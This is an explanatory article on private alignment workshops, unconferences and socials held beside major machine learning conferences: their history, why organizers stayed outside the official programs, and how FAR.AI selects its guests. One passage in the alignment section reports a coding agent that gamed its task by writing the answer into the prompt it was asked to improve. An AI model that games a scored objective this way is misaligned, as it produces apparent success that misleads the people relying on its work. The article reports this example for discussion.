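# Invitation-Only Alignment Workshops, Unconferences and Socials Held Beside Major Machine Learning Conferences

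## What these gatherings are and when they were held

Since 2018, people who work on AI safety have held their own meetings in the same cities, and mostly in the same weeks, as the large machine learning conferences. Some are workshops for invited guests. Others are unconferences, where participants set the program, or evening socials with food, drinks and little set program. The organizers run these meetings independently of the conferences and decide who can attend. The largest series is the Alignment Workshop, which began in San Francisco in February 2023 and which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now runs.

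### The conferences and their official programs

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, has three main conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) meets in spring, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in summer, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) around December. All three move from city to city. Researchers publish there much as other scientists publish in journals, and they also go to meet one another. According to Stony Brook University's page *NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS includes invited talks, demonstrations, symposia, talks and posters on refereed papers, a professional exposition, tutorials, and workshops on particular topics, which are less formal than the rest.

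The official program consists of the events that a conference itself selects and lists. NeurIPS is holding its 2026 meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. In Sydney, the main site, it opens on 6 December with an expo day, followed by a day of tutorials, three days of the main conference, and two days of workshops and competitions. Each part has its own application and deadline. Full papers were due on 6 May, workshop proposals on 6 June, and proposals for socials on 5 September.

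An official workshop is a one-day meeting on a theme, open to anyone with the right conference ticket, and its organizers must submit a proposal and compete for a place. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals for 2026 and accepted 102, about 22%. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal's science, organizers, speakers, logistics and fit with NeurIPS. NeurIPS then tried to balance the accepted workshops across research areas, so some topics faced stiffer competition than others.

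Affinity events and socials are smaller parts of the program. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Affinity Events* (Cintas, Sahni and colleagues, 2026) explains that affinity groups bring together people who share an identity, and that their workshops are less strict about topic than regular ones because they aim to form a community. A social is an informal meetup on a theme. NeurIPS (2025) announced several official socials, including one on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the British government, planned a 30-minute panel for it, followed by a few audience questions and drinks.

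Safety researchers have also used the conferences' official workshops, and some have taken part in both these and the gatherings held alongside them. ICLR first hosted workshops on particular topics in 2019, and Victoria Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes one that she co-organized, partly to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Five years later Krakovna, of Google DeepMind, sat on the opening panel of an Alignment Workshop, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024).

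### Workshops, unconferences and socials outside the program

An off-program event is a gathering planned to coincide with a conference, at a nearby location, whose organizers run it and decide who can attend independently of the conference. Such events also occur outside AI safety. For example, Poolside, a company that builds AI models, advertised its evening mixer beside NeurIPS as a "closed gathering" for top researchers and engineers.

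The most formal safety events are curated workshops. The organizers choose the guests and invite the main speakers, and talks fill most of the day. People who want to attend submit an expression of interest, which does not guarantee an invitation. At an unconference, the participants propose and lead the sessions, usually small discussions and lightning talks of five to ten minutes. Socials are the least demanding for hosts and guests. At *ML Safety Social NeurIPS 2022*, held in a room of the New Orleans convention center, the hosts offered guests the chance to "meet peers who may have read your papers".

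Hosts may run socials both inside and outside the official conference program. For NeurIPS 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped run an official panel and also gave its own party, at a venue it described as a 20-minute walk from the San Diego convention center. Socials also vary in how open they are. The San Diego party had a waitlist. For an earlier social in Vancouver, UK AISI welcomed "anyone connected to or interested in AI safety", but the hosts had to approve each registration.

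Some events combine several kinds of gathering. Tan reports that in Vienna in July 2024, 129 people took part in the curated workshop on the Sunday, around 250 researchers came to an open social afterwards, and nearly 100 joined an unconference on the Monday. A single attendance figure for such an event may therefore cover only one part of it.

### Alignment, field-building and FAR.AI

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) recounts an example that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT gave in Seoul. He had asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to improve the prompt for a toy planning problem. The agent wrote the answer into the prompt, which produced a perfect but useless solution. He said this happens because developers train models on goals that a computer can score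 automatically, and the models optimize for those at the expense of the goals people care about, which nobody knows how to score.

This failure is a nuisance in a toy problem, but researchers worry about it in systems with far more power to act. At the first Alignment Workshop, for example, Paul Christiano gave a talk titled "How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover". Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes the misuse of AI and how governments should oversee it. Despite their name, the Alignment Workshops have covered all of these.

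Field-building is work meant to bring more people into a research field and connect those already in it. FAR.AI began in July 2022 and has done this work almost from the start. By its end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it had 12 full-time staff, 13 academic papers and a coworking space in Berkeley with about 40 members. It also ran workshops, mainly for machine learning researchers, where they could learn about AI safety and find collaborators. It reasoned that avoiding the risks of advanced AI would take "not just more productive contributors, but also more contributors".

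FAR.AI's co-founders, chief executive Adam Gleave and president Karl Berzins, still lead it, but its description of itself has changed. On its current introductory page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, it describes field-building as a step between in-house research and the adoption of safety techniques by AI developers and governments. It says its meetings and grants are meant to "build a broader research field around our initial ideas". Taken literally, that is narrower than recruiting people to AI safety at large. This is only one line on a web page, and the workshop programs range well beyond FAR.AI's own research, but the stated aim is still relevant because FAR.AI also draws up the guest list.

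### From Montreal to Seoul

The unconferences came first. Horizon Events, the Canadian nonprofit behind them, lists three that it held at NeurIPS, in 2018, 2019 and 2022, in its funding proposal *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events*. Gleave was at the first, years before he co-founded FAR.AI, and Horizon Events still quotes him calling it "a great place to meet others with shared research interests". The exact days of the first two are uncertain, but NeurIPS ran from 2 to 8 December 2018 in Montreal, according to Microsoft, and from 8 to 14 December 2019 in Vancouver, according to the conference's program booklet, *VANCOUVER 2019*.

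The nonprofit, now called Horizon Omega, later moved its unconferences online. It counted about 280 registrations in 2023 and 400 in 2024, but only some 60 to 100 people took part in the 2024 sessions, according to its *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*. It planned a hybrid unconference for 2026 but had not yet secured funding, according to its *HΩ 2025 Review*.

The Alignment Workshop does not appear to have begun as a FAR.AI event. FAR.AI's page *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* credits the first meeting to researchers from universities and leading industry labs. FAR.AI's review of 2023 mentions only two workshops of its own that year, the one in New Orleans and an international dialogue among senior scientists. But FAR.AI now lists San Francisco as the start of the series, and its list of *Past Events* has eight Alignment Workshops. The attendance figures in the table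 cover only the main event, not socials or other side meetings.

| Date | Event | Place | Host conference | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | AI Safety Unconference | Montreal | NeurIPS 2018 | not known |
| December 2019 | AI Safety Unconference | Vancouver | NeurIPS 2019 | not known |
| 28 November 2022 | AI Safety Unconference | New Orleans | NeurIPS 2022 | not known (limit of 100) |
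| 27–28 February 2023 | Alignment Workshop | San Francisco | none | 80 |
| 10–11 December 2023 | Alignment Workshop | New Orleans | NeurIPS 2023 | 149 |
| 21 July 2024 | Alignment Workshop | Vienna | ICML 2024 | 129 |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Alignment Workshop | Santa Cruz, California | none | not known |
| 23 April 2025 | Alignment Workshop | Singapore | ICLR 2025 | over 150 |
| 1–2 December 2025 | Alignment Workshop | San Diego | NeurIPS 2025 | over 300 |
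| 2–3 March 2026 | Alignment Workshop | London | none | more than 200 |
| 6 July 2026 | Alignment Workshop | Seoul | ICML 2026 | nearly 200 |

All the attendance figures come from the organizers, and the later ones are round numbers, but they still show growth between editions held beside the same conference. The workshop beside NeurIPS doubled in two years, from the 149 participants FAR.AI reports in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) to the 300 or more in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The workshop beside ICML grew by about half between Vienna and Seoul. The only edition beside ICLR so far took place the day before the conference opened, and FAR.AI's staff put attendance at over 150 in *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

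Five of the eight workshops took place beside a conference. Of the other three, the London meeting drew more than 200 people, by FAR.AI's count in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). London may be a special case, because many of the speakers came from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, which have large staffs in the city. Even so, FAR.AI evidently does not need NeurIPS to attract a large audience, so any benefit of meeting beside it must be something other than higher attendance. One possible benefit is geographic reach, since the series has met in Vienna, Singapore and Seoul alongside conferences but only in northern California and London on its own.

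The three conferences make ten meetings from NeurIPS 2023 to the NeurIPS that opens on 6 December 2026, and an Alignment Workshop has accompanied every second one. That may be policy or just what the staff can manage. FAR.AI's *Events* page in November 2026 lists nothing beside NeurIPS 2026 and gives the next Alignment Workshop as San Francisco, 24–25 April 2027. This gap is weak evidence of a change in plans, since FAR.AI also skipped ICLR 2026. It has also continued to meet beside other organizations' conferences. In May 2026 it ran a smaller workshop, on ways to verify how AI is developed, beside a computer security conference in San Francisco.

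Groups other than FAR.AI also hosted events in 2026. The newsletter *AI Safety Events & Training* (AISafety.com, 2026) announced a workshop on AI and democracy in Seoul on 5 July, the day before the Alignment Workshop there. Two nonprofits, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation, hosted it as a satellite of ICML. In January, safety researchers met for an evening social in Singapore beside AAAI, another large AI conference. SGInnovate's announcement, *AI Safety Social*, describes it as following a "successful tradition" of such socials at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML.

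NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all have official workshops, and safety researchers have run some of them, so why did the organizers of these events prefer to hold them outside the conferences? Anyone with a conference ticket can attend the official workshops it covers, whereas a place at an Alignment Workshop depends on an invitation. If people find their collaborators and research topics at such meetings, the guest list may have some influence on who enters the field.

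## Why organizers stayed outside the official program

An official workshop takes about six months to arrange, and the conferences turn down most of the groups that offer to run one. NeurIPS set a June deadline for workshops held on 11 to 13 December. ICLR stopped taking proposals for its April 2027 meeting on 9 October 2026. A group that decides in October to gather safety researchers at NeurIPS that winter has missed every deadline, including the one for socials, and can only hold its own event. Organizers planned the 2022 unconference that late, and one of them apologized for the short notice.

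### What an official workshop demands

A NeurIPS proposal can have up to three pages on the workshop and two on its organizers. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask applicants to list their invited speakers and say which have agreed, estimate attendance, describe the diversity of the team, and explain why the workshop should happen now. Applicants must also show how it would differ from the hundreds of workshops NeurIPS has already held.

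The number of rooms limits how many workshop proposals a conference can accept. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals for its meeting in Rio de Janeiro. ICML accepted a smaller share, 44 of 247. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026), the two workshop chairs, describe making the selection without outside reviewers. They first removed proposals with shortcomings, such as unconfirmed speakers or vague roles for the organizers. They were confident that all of the roughly 70 left would have made great workshops. They then grouped these by topic, read them again and settled the list in video calls, and they admit that some decisions reflected "our personal taste as scientists". A proposal with no such shortcomings therefore still had a more than one in three chance of being rejected at the last stage.

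| Conference | Valid proposals | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |

Successful applicants must then follow the conference's rules. All three conferences allow at most eight organizers per workshop. At NeurIPS and ICLR, nobody may help organize more than two proposals, and organizers may not give talks at their own workshop, though they can briefly introduce it or moderate a panel. NeurIPS also bars people with close personal ties to an organizer, such as the organizer's PhD students, from submitting papers. For 2027, ICLR limits each invited speaker to two proposals and requires every workshop to nominate an outside researcher to help review the others.

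A call for papers is close to compulsory for official workshops. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues) requires workshops to give contributed work a prominent place in the program, and ICML considers room for such work when selecting workshops. NeurIPS leaves the choice to organizers but urges them to give more time to contributed talks and posters. NeurIPS organizers who invite papers must manage them through OpenReview, a public website for peer review, and tell every author the outcome by a fixed date, which in 2026 was 29 September. NeurIPS threatened to withhold free tickets from workshops that missed the deadline, or to cancel them.

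The Alignment Workshop held in New Orleans in 2023 would not have fit these rules well. It lasted two days, while official workshops last one. It had a keynote, 12 other presentations and 25 lightning talks, and Zamzmi and colleagues list inviting a dozen or more speakers as a common fault in proposals. Adam Gleave, whose organization, FAR.AI, hosted the meeting, gave one of the main talks. The comparison is a little unfair because the rules are from 2026, and NeurIPS introduced some of its limits only this year. Still, FAR.AI would have had to redesign the event to bring it into the conference.

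### What the organizers said they wanted

Organizers have said a good deal about what their meetings were for and very little about why they held them outside the conferences.

Ilya Sutskever (2023), then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the fullest early explanation in *Opening Remarks* at the first Alignment Workshop, in San Francisco. He told the guests that the intention was to "get mainstream machine learning researchers exposed to ideas in AI alignment". Sutskever thought that history had driven the two fields apart. Early alignment thinkers had asked what would happen if a machine could do science and engineering by itself, even though the computers of their day were far from able to. Machine learning researchers had lived through the "AI winter", a long period of slow computers and disappointed hopes, and had learned to distrust anyone who expected fast progress. Their own programs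 could barely recognize a handwritten digit, so they found talk of superintelligence too crazy to take seriously.

Sutskever thought this attitude had made sense in the 1990s but was no longer useful by the late 2010s. He wanted to change it by teaching the basics of what the alignment problems are and why they are hard. He hoped the meeting would be a step towards making AGI safety a mainstream subject in machine learning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

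FAR.AI took over the teaching aim later that year. It wanted researchers to find collaborators and to "remain engaged in the field" afterwards, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, opened the New Orleans meeting with a slightly different emphasis. According to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, he wanted to bridge different approaches to the risks of AI and concentrate on concrete research directions, a goal for people who already accept that there is a problem but disagree about how to work on it.

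Both aims remained two years later. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) welcomed many newcomers to the series and asked for a debate. Some attendees saw the rapid rise in test scores as a sign that human-level AI was near, while others thought the tests left out most of what scientists and engineers do. Gleave was unsure which view was right and hoped the two camps might devise an evaluation to settle the question.

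In 2022, the unconference organizers had the more modest aim of fostering useful social contact among people interested in any aspect of AI safety. Gleave's praise for the small discussion groups at the earlier meetings suggests that the 2018 event served the same purpose, but that is a guest's view, not the organizers' own reason.

None of these aims requires a private event. The NeurIPS chairs describe workshops as a way to bring people with common interests together and form communities. Sutskever's aim even seems to favor the official program, because the mainstream researchers he wanted to reach were all at the conferences. The reasons for staying outside it therefore have to be inferred from what an independent host can do that an official one cannot.

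### What an independent event gains

Organizers probably stayed outside the official program mainly to control the guest list. The organizers of an official workshop cannot choose their audience or guarantee that a particular person will be able to attend. NeurIPS (2026) reserves one place for the presenting author of each paper in its core tracks and one for each workshop contribution. Everyone else, including co-authors, registers on a first-come, first-served basis, and then joins a waiting list whose order is partly random. Tickets for the main conference at ICML 2026 sold out. Each official workshop gets a few free registrations, five at NeurIPS and ICML and four at ICLR, which cover little more than the main speakers.

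People who choose to attend a safety workshop are mostly interested already, while Sutskever wanted to reach those who had never given the subject much thought. A personal invitation from a respected colleague may bring in a sceptic whom a listing in a conference program would not. Sutskever did not make this argument, but it would explain why a meeting meant for the mainstream was invitation-only. Invitations also let a host bring in people with no other reason to buy a conference ticket. The guests in New Orleans included staff of government agencies and nonprofits.

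Independent hosts can also choose their dates. The conferences hold their official workshops after the main sessions, while the Alignment Workshops that accompany a conference come at the start or just before it. In Seoul, FAR.AI's guests met on Monday 6 July, ICML's main sessions began on the Tuesday, and its official workshops followed on the Friday and Saturday. People who discovered a common interest on the Monday had the rest of the week to pursue it, instead of discovering it at a Saturday workshop when they were about to fly home. The next edition, in San Francisco, seems to follow the same pattern, ending four days before ICLR's own workshops begin in that city.

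The most obvious reason to meet beside a conference is to draw guests whose employers or universities have already paid for their flights. Official and private workshops both benefit from this, and neither NeurIPS nor ICML pays for workshop speakers to travel, so an official workshop has no advantage in travel funding. The benefit depends on guests going to the same place, though, and this year NeurIPS is spread over three continents. A host in Sydney would miss everyone who chose Paris. That may be why FAR.AI has listed nothing beside NeurIPS this year, though no reason appears in its listings.

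Privacy is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Official workshops are fairly public. NeurIPS offers to stream and record them, ICML asks organizers to put their content online, and Araujo and colleagues judged ICLR proposals partly on what the workshops would offer people who could not attend. An independent host can decide what to make public from each session. But the organizers of the San Francisco workshop published recordings and transcripts of the talks, including the audience's questions and interruptions. They probably would not have done so if they had gone outside the conferences mainly to keep the discussion private.

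Finally, an independent host does not depend on a program committee, which matters much more to an organization that wants to run a series than to someone planning a single event. NeurIPS gives an established series no credit for its history. The ICML chairs say that the first or second workshop on a theme has a better chance than a long-running one, because they want to give new groups a turn. FAR.AI employs staff to organize events and could not sensibly plan their work around a one-in-five chance of getting a room. Competition on this scale is recent, however, so it is a weaker explanation for the early events and cannot explain what a few organizers in Montreal decided in 2018. According to Neu and Paquette, ICML had only about 150 proposals in 2025, against 247 a year later.

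### What an independent event gives up

The conference gives official workshops much of what a private host has to find elsewhere. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) promises each one a meeting room or hall, microphones, a panel table, poster boards, live streaming and recording. Organizers pay only for extras such as catering. The workshop also appears in the program that every attendee consults, which advertises it for free to the people most likely to come.

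A listing in the official program is also an endorsement, because it shows other researchers that reviewers from their own field thought the topic deserved a day of the conference. This arguably mattered more than the room, since many of those researchers had considered the subject too crazy to take seriously. A private host can partly make up for the missing endorsement by inviting famous speakers. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, gave the keynote in New Orleans. But a guest list of 149 people can't show that the field at large has accepted the subject.

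Junior researchers lose the most when a meeting has no papers. A lightning talk at a private meeting lacks the benefits of an accepted workshop paper. NeurIPS workshop papers are "non-archival", so they do not appear in the conference's proceedings, but they are reviewed and give a student something to present and put on a CV. An accepted paper also secures a reserved NeurIPS registration for one author. ICLR presses workshop organizers to announce their decisions on time because some contributors need the result to apply for financial assistance or a visa letter.

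Finally, an independent event with an application form or a guest list loses the researchers who have a free hour, see an interesting title and sit down at the back. If the event is meant to introduce newcomers to AI safety, these are the people the organizers would like to have.

### Whether the conferences shut safety out

Conferences' reluctance to include AI safety explains only part of why its researchers met elsewhere, because they were getting official workshops well before 2023. There is some evidence of that reluctance. Gleave (2023), in *AGI Safety*, recalled a time when an AI researcher could barely mention AGI without being dismissed, and Sutskever did not describe AGI as "no longer a dirty word" until 2023.

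Krakovna co-organized the 2019 ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning*. Its organizers wanted to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together and to make other attendees more aware that a positive impact "does not come for free", in the words of the workshop's listing. About 100 people came.

The papers show the limits of this approach. Of the 35 that the workshop accepted, Krakovna counted only five on long-term safety or value alignment. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail. The topic was this common because it had made up half of the near-term submissions. Panelists found some common ground between near-term and long-term problems, noting for example that a system exploiting a flaw in its reward function resembles one that has found an adversarial example. But they also heard a warning that solutions to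 near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones. An open call brings in papers on whatever people already work on, so organizers who want to spend a day on a problem that few people study have to invite the speakers.

By NeurIPS 2022, safety researchers had two places in the official program as well as a private event. The official ML Safety Workshop covered model robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning to reduce wider risks, such as by strengthening cyberdefense. Its organizers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to explicitly discuss existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained well how their work related to such risks. The second half looks like a response to the difficulty ICLR's workshop had run into, with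 the organizers keeping the call for papers open and using money to steer submissions.

The official social was much looser. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) suggested topics such as "Concrete Threat Models" and recommended an app for arranging one-to-one meetings. The unconference took place nearby on 28 November.

| | Official ML Safety Workshop | Official ML Safety Social | Private unconference |
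|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | conference registration | conference registration | free, by application, up to 100 people |
| Output | reviewed papers and prizes | new contacts, no papers | discussions and short talks, no papers |
| Purpose | encourage and reward safety research, including work on existential risk | let people meet authors, readers and possible collaborators | foster contact and discussion among people interested in safety |

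Some people helped organize more than one of these events. Orpheus Lummis helped organize both the social and the unconference. The Center for AI Safety was a partner in the unconference, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, was an organizer of the official workshop. A year later, in New Orleans, Gleave thanked Hendrycks as a co-organizer of the Alignment Workshop. These people had just gotten into the official program and still wanted a private meeting, so exclusion cannot have been the reason, at least for them. They more likely wanted something an official workshop does not do well, such as a whole day of conversation in small groups.

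Outsiders cannot tell whether the conferences have treated safety proposals fairly or reject them more often than others, because the conferences list the workshops they accept but publish nothing comparable on those they reject. Safety is well represented in the 2026 lists, however. ICML accepted workshops on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers), technical AI governance, and pluralistic alignment, which concerns AI that serves people with differing values. It also accepted one on the safety and security of AI agents, and NeurIPS has accepted that workshop's third edition for Sydney.

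Safety has since become so popular that it may no longer help a workshop proposal stand out. In its advice to 2026 applicants, ICML uses "AI Safety" as its example of a topic that may interest many people "but will not likely distinguish your proposal from other proposals". It recommends something narrower, such as how models represent uncertainty when data differ from their training data. The NeurIPS chairs also complain about proposals that are too broad. An Alignment Workshop puts interpretability, robustness, oversight and governance on one program, and Ngo's stated aim was for people from each field to hear the others. That breadth would count against it in an application today, though its parts might be welcome as separate workshops.

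### The size of the conferences

More than 20,000 people attended ICML 2026 in person, according to a conference post that AIhub (2026) reproduced. The Seoul Alignment Workshop had nearly 200 participants, about 1% as many.

A crowd this large is a good reason to hold a smaller meeting. Two researchers with the same unusual problem could easily spend a week at ICML without meeting, and they are much more likely to find each other in a room of 200 people chosen for their interest in alignment. The crowd also makes the official program more valuable for reaching new people. ICML spread its 44 workshops over two days, so about 22 ran at a time. If everyone had stayed to the end and split up evenly, each workshop would have had around 900 people. Many leave early, and some topics draw far more people than others, but even a third of that number would have exceeded FAR.AI's audience in Seoul.

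Conference size explains less about how the practice began. The San Francisco organizers brought together 80 people in February 2023, when no conference was in town, so they evidently wanted a small, selected group for its own sake.

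## Who is admitted and how they are chosen

FAR.AI invites some people to its Alignment Workshops directly and considers others who submit an expression of interest. It calls the workshops "invite-only", but a newcomer who is put off by that phrase may be making a mistake.

The first workshop probably relied on direct invitations. *Alignment Workshop Talks* describes the 80 guests as among "the world's leading machine learning researchers" but does not explain how the organizers, who worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University, chose them. When the organizers published the recordings, they added a form for machine learning researchers who wanted to come to later meetings. By September 2025, FAR.AI was advertising the San Diego workshop on social media, including in a post aimed at people whose papers NeurIPS had just accepted.

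Other organizers also use "invite-only" loosely, for events that accept applications. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* describes an event held during NeurIPS 2025 as "free but invite-only" and links to an application form in the same sentence. FAR.AI did much the same for a meeting it co-hosted in Massachusetts in September 2026. It wrote in *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* that interested people could apply and that it would review applications as they arrived.

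### What applicants tell FAR.AI

FAR.AI uses one form for all its events, including for prospective speakers, according to *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. Most of the required answers on the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* are short. Applicants give their position and employer (people without one can write "Independent"), pick one category for their work, and choose the events that interest them. They also state whether they already do AI safety research, what they most lack to do more of it, what they are looking for, and how they heard about the events.

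The longer answers probably matter more. FAR.AI asks for a brief account of the applicant's experience and interest in alignment, one to three sentences on research areas, and the questions the applicant hopes to make progress on. It marks none of these as required, but an applicant who left them blank would give staff little reason to send an invitation. It describes a link to Google Scholar, which lists a researcher's publications and citations, as "highly preferred", and asks for LinkedIn profiles and personal websites only if the applicant has them.

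Applicants to the London workshop in March 2026 also had to name the people they hoped to meet, according to Kyungeun Lim's *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026). The current general form has no such question. The question would help organizers see which guests are in demand and whether an applicant has thought about how to use other attendees' time over the two days. But it is harder for applicants who do not yet know who works on what.

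FAR.AI tells applicants that it "may be in touch" if their background and interests fit an upcoming event, and not to expect a reply otherwise. An applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether the staff rejected the application, have not read it yet, or are keeping it for an event in another city.

### Who decides

FAR.AI's job advertisements give the most detail about who chooses the guests. In *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, a vacancy that closed in October 2025, FAR.AI wanted someone to set "attendee metrics" for its main events and run the application and selection processes. It did not define the metrics, which may be targets for the number of guests from universities, companies and governments, or for the share who are new to the field. Another advertisement, *Technical Event Operations Specialist*, lists the task of organizing information about attendees so that FAR.AI's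 leaders can make decisions efficiently. So the events staff run the process, and the leaders have some part in the choice.

Al-Hussein Saqr now manages the series. According to his FAR.AI profile, he previously led the Zurich AI Safety Day conference and planned community events for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

A later advertisement for the same kind of job, *Senior Programs & Strategy Manager @FAR.AI*, listed on the job board Remotive, describes direct invitations more explicitly. The work starts with a "theory of change", an account of how the event should bring about its intended result. The manager then works out which expertise and perspectives the event needs, helps draw up a list of target participants, and sends the first invitations. FAR.AI wanted someone who could look beyond the most prominent names and spot who was missing from a draft list of speakers.

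If the staff work this way, they are choosing a mix of people, so an applicant's chances depend on who else is coming. A good interpretability researcher could lose a place to a less accomplished lawyer because the workshop already has twenty interpretability researchers and no lawyers. That would be a sensible way to plan a discussion, but not being invited would then be weak evidence about the quality of a person's work. However, job advertisements describe what an employer hopes a new hire will do, and the staff may have chosen guests for any particular workshop differently.

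FAR.AI also names a program committee for some editions and has not explained what these committees do. Program committees at academic conferences review submitted papers, but the Alignment Workshops have no call for papers. According to FAR.AI's 2025 advertisement, the manager runs the selection while "coordinating with program committees", so committee members probably propose topics, speakers and guests from their own fields. They may also comment on applications.

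The committees' membership fits that reading. For Vienna in 2024, Tan lists Brad Knox, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin; Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of UK AISI; Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; and Adam Gleave. Between them they knew people in universities, a frontier lab, a government institute and AI policy. For Seoul, FAR.AI's event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, names only Kimin Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai. The speakers there included researchers from Fudan, Tsinghua University and Alibaba, as well as Myuhng-Joo Kim of Korea's AI safety institute. Committee members in South Korea and China could help FAR.AI, which is based in California, find researchers it did not know, but the program alone cannot show that the committee found these speakers.

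Committee members also often appear on stage. In Vienna, Phuong gave a talk, Trager sat on the opening panel and Gleave moderated it. FAR.AI's page *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists a committee of five, four of whom gave talks: Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon and Gleave. NeurIPS forbids this at its official workshops. The overlap is not surprising, since FAR.AI wants experts for both jobs, but outsiders cannot check whether the committee considered other speakers for those slots.

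### From invitation to badge

Once FAR.AI has chosen its guests, the operations specialist keeps a database of attendees, sends personalized emails about transport, payment and access to the event's online platforms, and follows up with people who have not replied. Guests may have to buy a ticket.

Attendees get access to Swapcard, an app that lists who is attending and lets them book one-to-one meetings, often before they arrive. Journalists follow separate rules. In Seoul they had to wear a press badge, and FAR.AI added a press label to their online profiles that they could not change.

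### A newcomer's account

Lim's essay is an unusually detailed first-hand account of the process. She worked in physics and then in machine learning in industry before entering AI safety through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England. The London workshop was her first in the field, and she warns readers that she may have missed things veterans take for granted.

The workshop's selectivity surprised her. She estimated that the fellowship accepts less than 1% of applicants, and that FAR.AI invited only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop. She knew of about four fellows from her cohort who were invited. If they were the only ones, about 27 had applied, and one more invitation would have raised the rate by almost four percentage points. This is one person's estimate for an edition that FAR.AI did not hold beside a conference, and it covers only fellows, most of whom were presumably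 early in their careers in the field. The rate could be far higher for professors or staff of frontier labs, and lower for people with no such fellowship.

Other guests began asking Lim for meetings before the workshop opened, and she scheduled three or four a day. Many more conversations started over coffee and meals, or when she joined other people's meetings. She was working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, and wanted a way to tell whether a method had removed dangerous knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it. She asked many people why researchers who look inside models tend to study activations, the values a model computes for a given input, rather than weights, the numbers fixed by training. Some preferred activations, while others asked what she was trying to find out, which she found more useful than any direct answer.

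Two people independently told Lim to talk to the same researcher, whose work overlapped with hers. He went through her project as though he were reviewing a paper. Another researcher showed her a paper in progress and suggested they might collaborate after the fellowship. Lim concluded that the talks had given her a quick survey of the field but that most of the value was in the conversations.

Lim had expected a less friendly crowd, and she thinks the selection helped. Everyone had "already passed a certain bar", so people began with some trust in one another and were willing to talk to a newcomer. This is plausible, since a senior researcher with thirty free minutes takes less of a risk on a stranger whose application somebody has already read. But Lim also credits Swapcard and the way the organizers ran the event, and she had no other safety workshop to compare it with. People who travel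 to a two-day meeting with an app for booking conversations probably want to talk anyway. Lim was also one of those who got in, and the fellows who did not would have had no chance to find the community approachable.

### How other events admit people

The free, 100-place unconference beside NeurIPS 2022 also took applications. Participants led the sessions, so the organizers did not have to pick speakers and an audience separately.

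Governments also run events with a guest list. South Korea's science ministry hosted the Seoul Forum on AI Safety and Security on 7 and 8 July 2026, starting the day after the Alignment Workshop there. The forum's page on the event-booking site Luma, *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)*, instructed people to register both there and on the official website. The organizers reviewed each application and promised to email applicants about their status, which FAR.AI does not promise. Attendees did not need to register for ICML, and the post-AGI workshop in San Diego likewise did not require NeurIPS registration.

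That independence can help people who can't get into the conferences. NeurIPS reserves places for presenting authors but not for everyone else who wants to attend, so a person without a paper may not get a place at the conference but can still attend a private event nearby if the host approves.

A few organizers have been more open about their criteria. The hosts of *TAISU*, a standalone technical AI safety unconference, required previous involvement in the field and gave examples of what qualified: attending one of several named training programs, working or interning at an established safety organization, or publishing a paper or a good enough blog post. OpenAI was vaguer about its 2016 *Machine Learning Unconference*. It promised to "tune the acceptance list" for a diversity of people and perspectives, and it named some of the people who had signed up early.

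People who do not get into an Alignment Workshop can often attend an open social in the evening. The New Orleans social drew over 500 guests, according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, more than three times the number at the workshop. Guests could meet many of the workshop attendees, but they did not get the talks or two days to follow up on a promising conversation.

### How selection can fail

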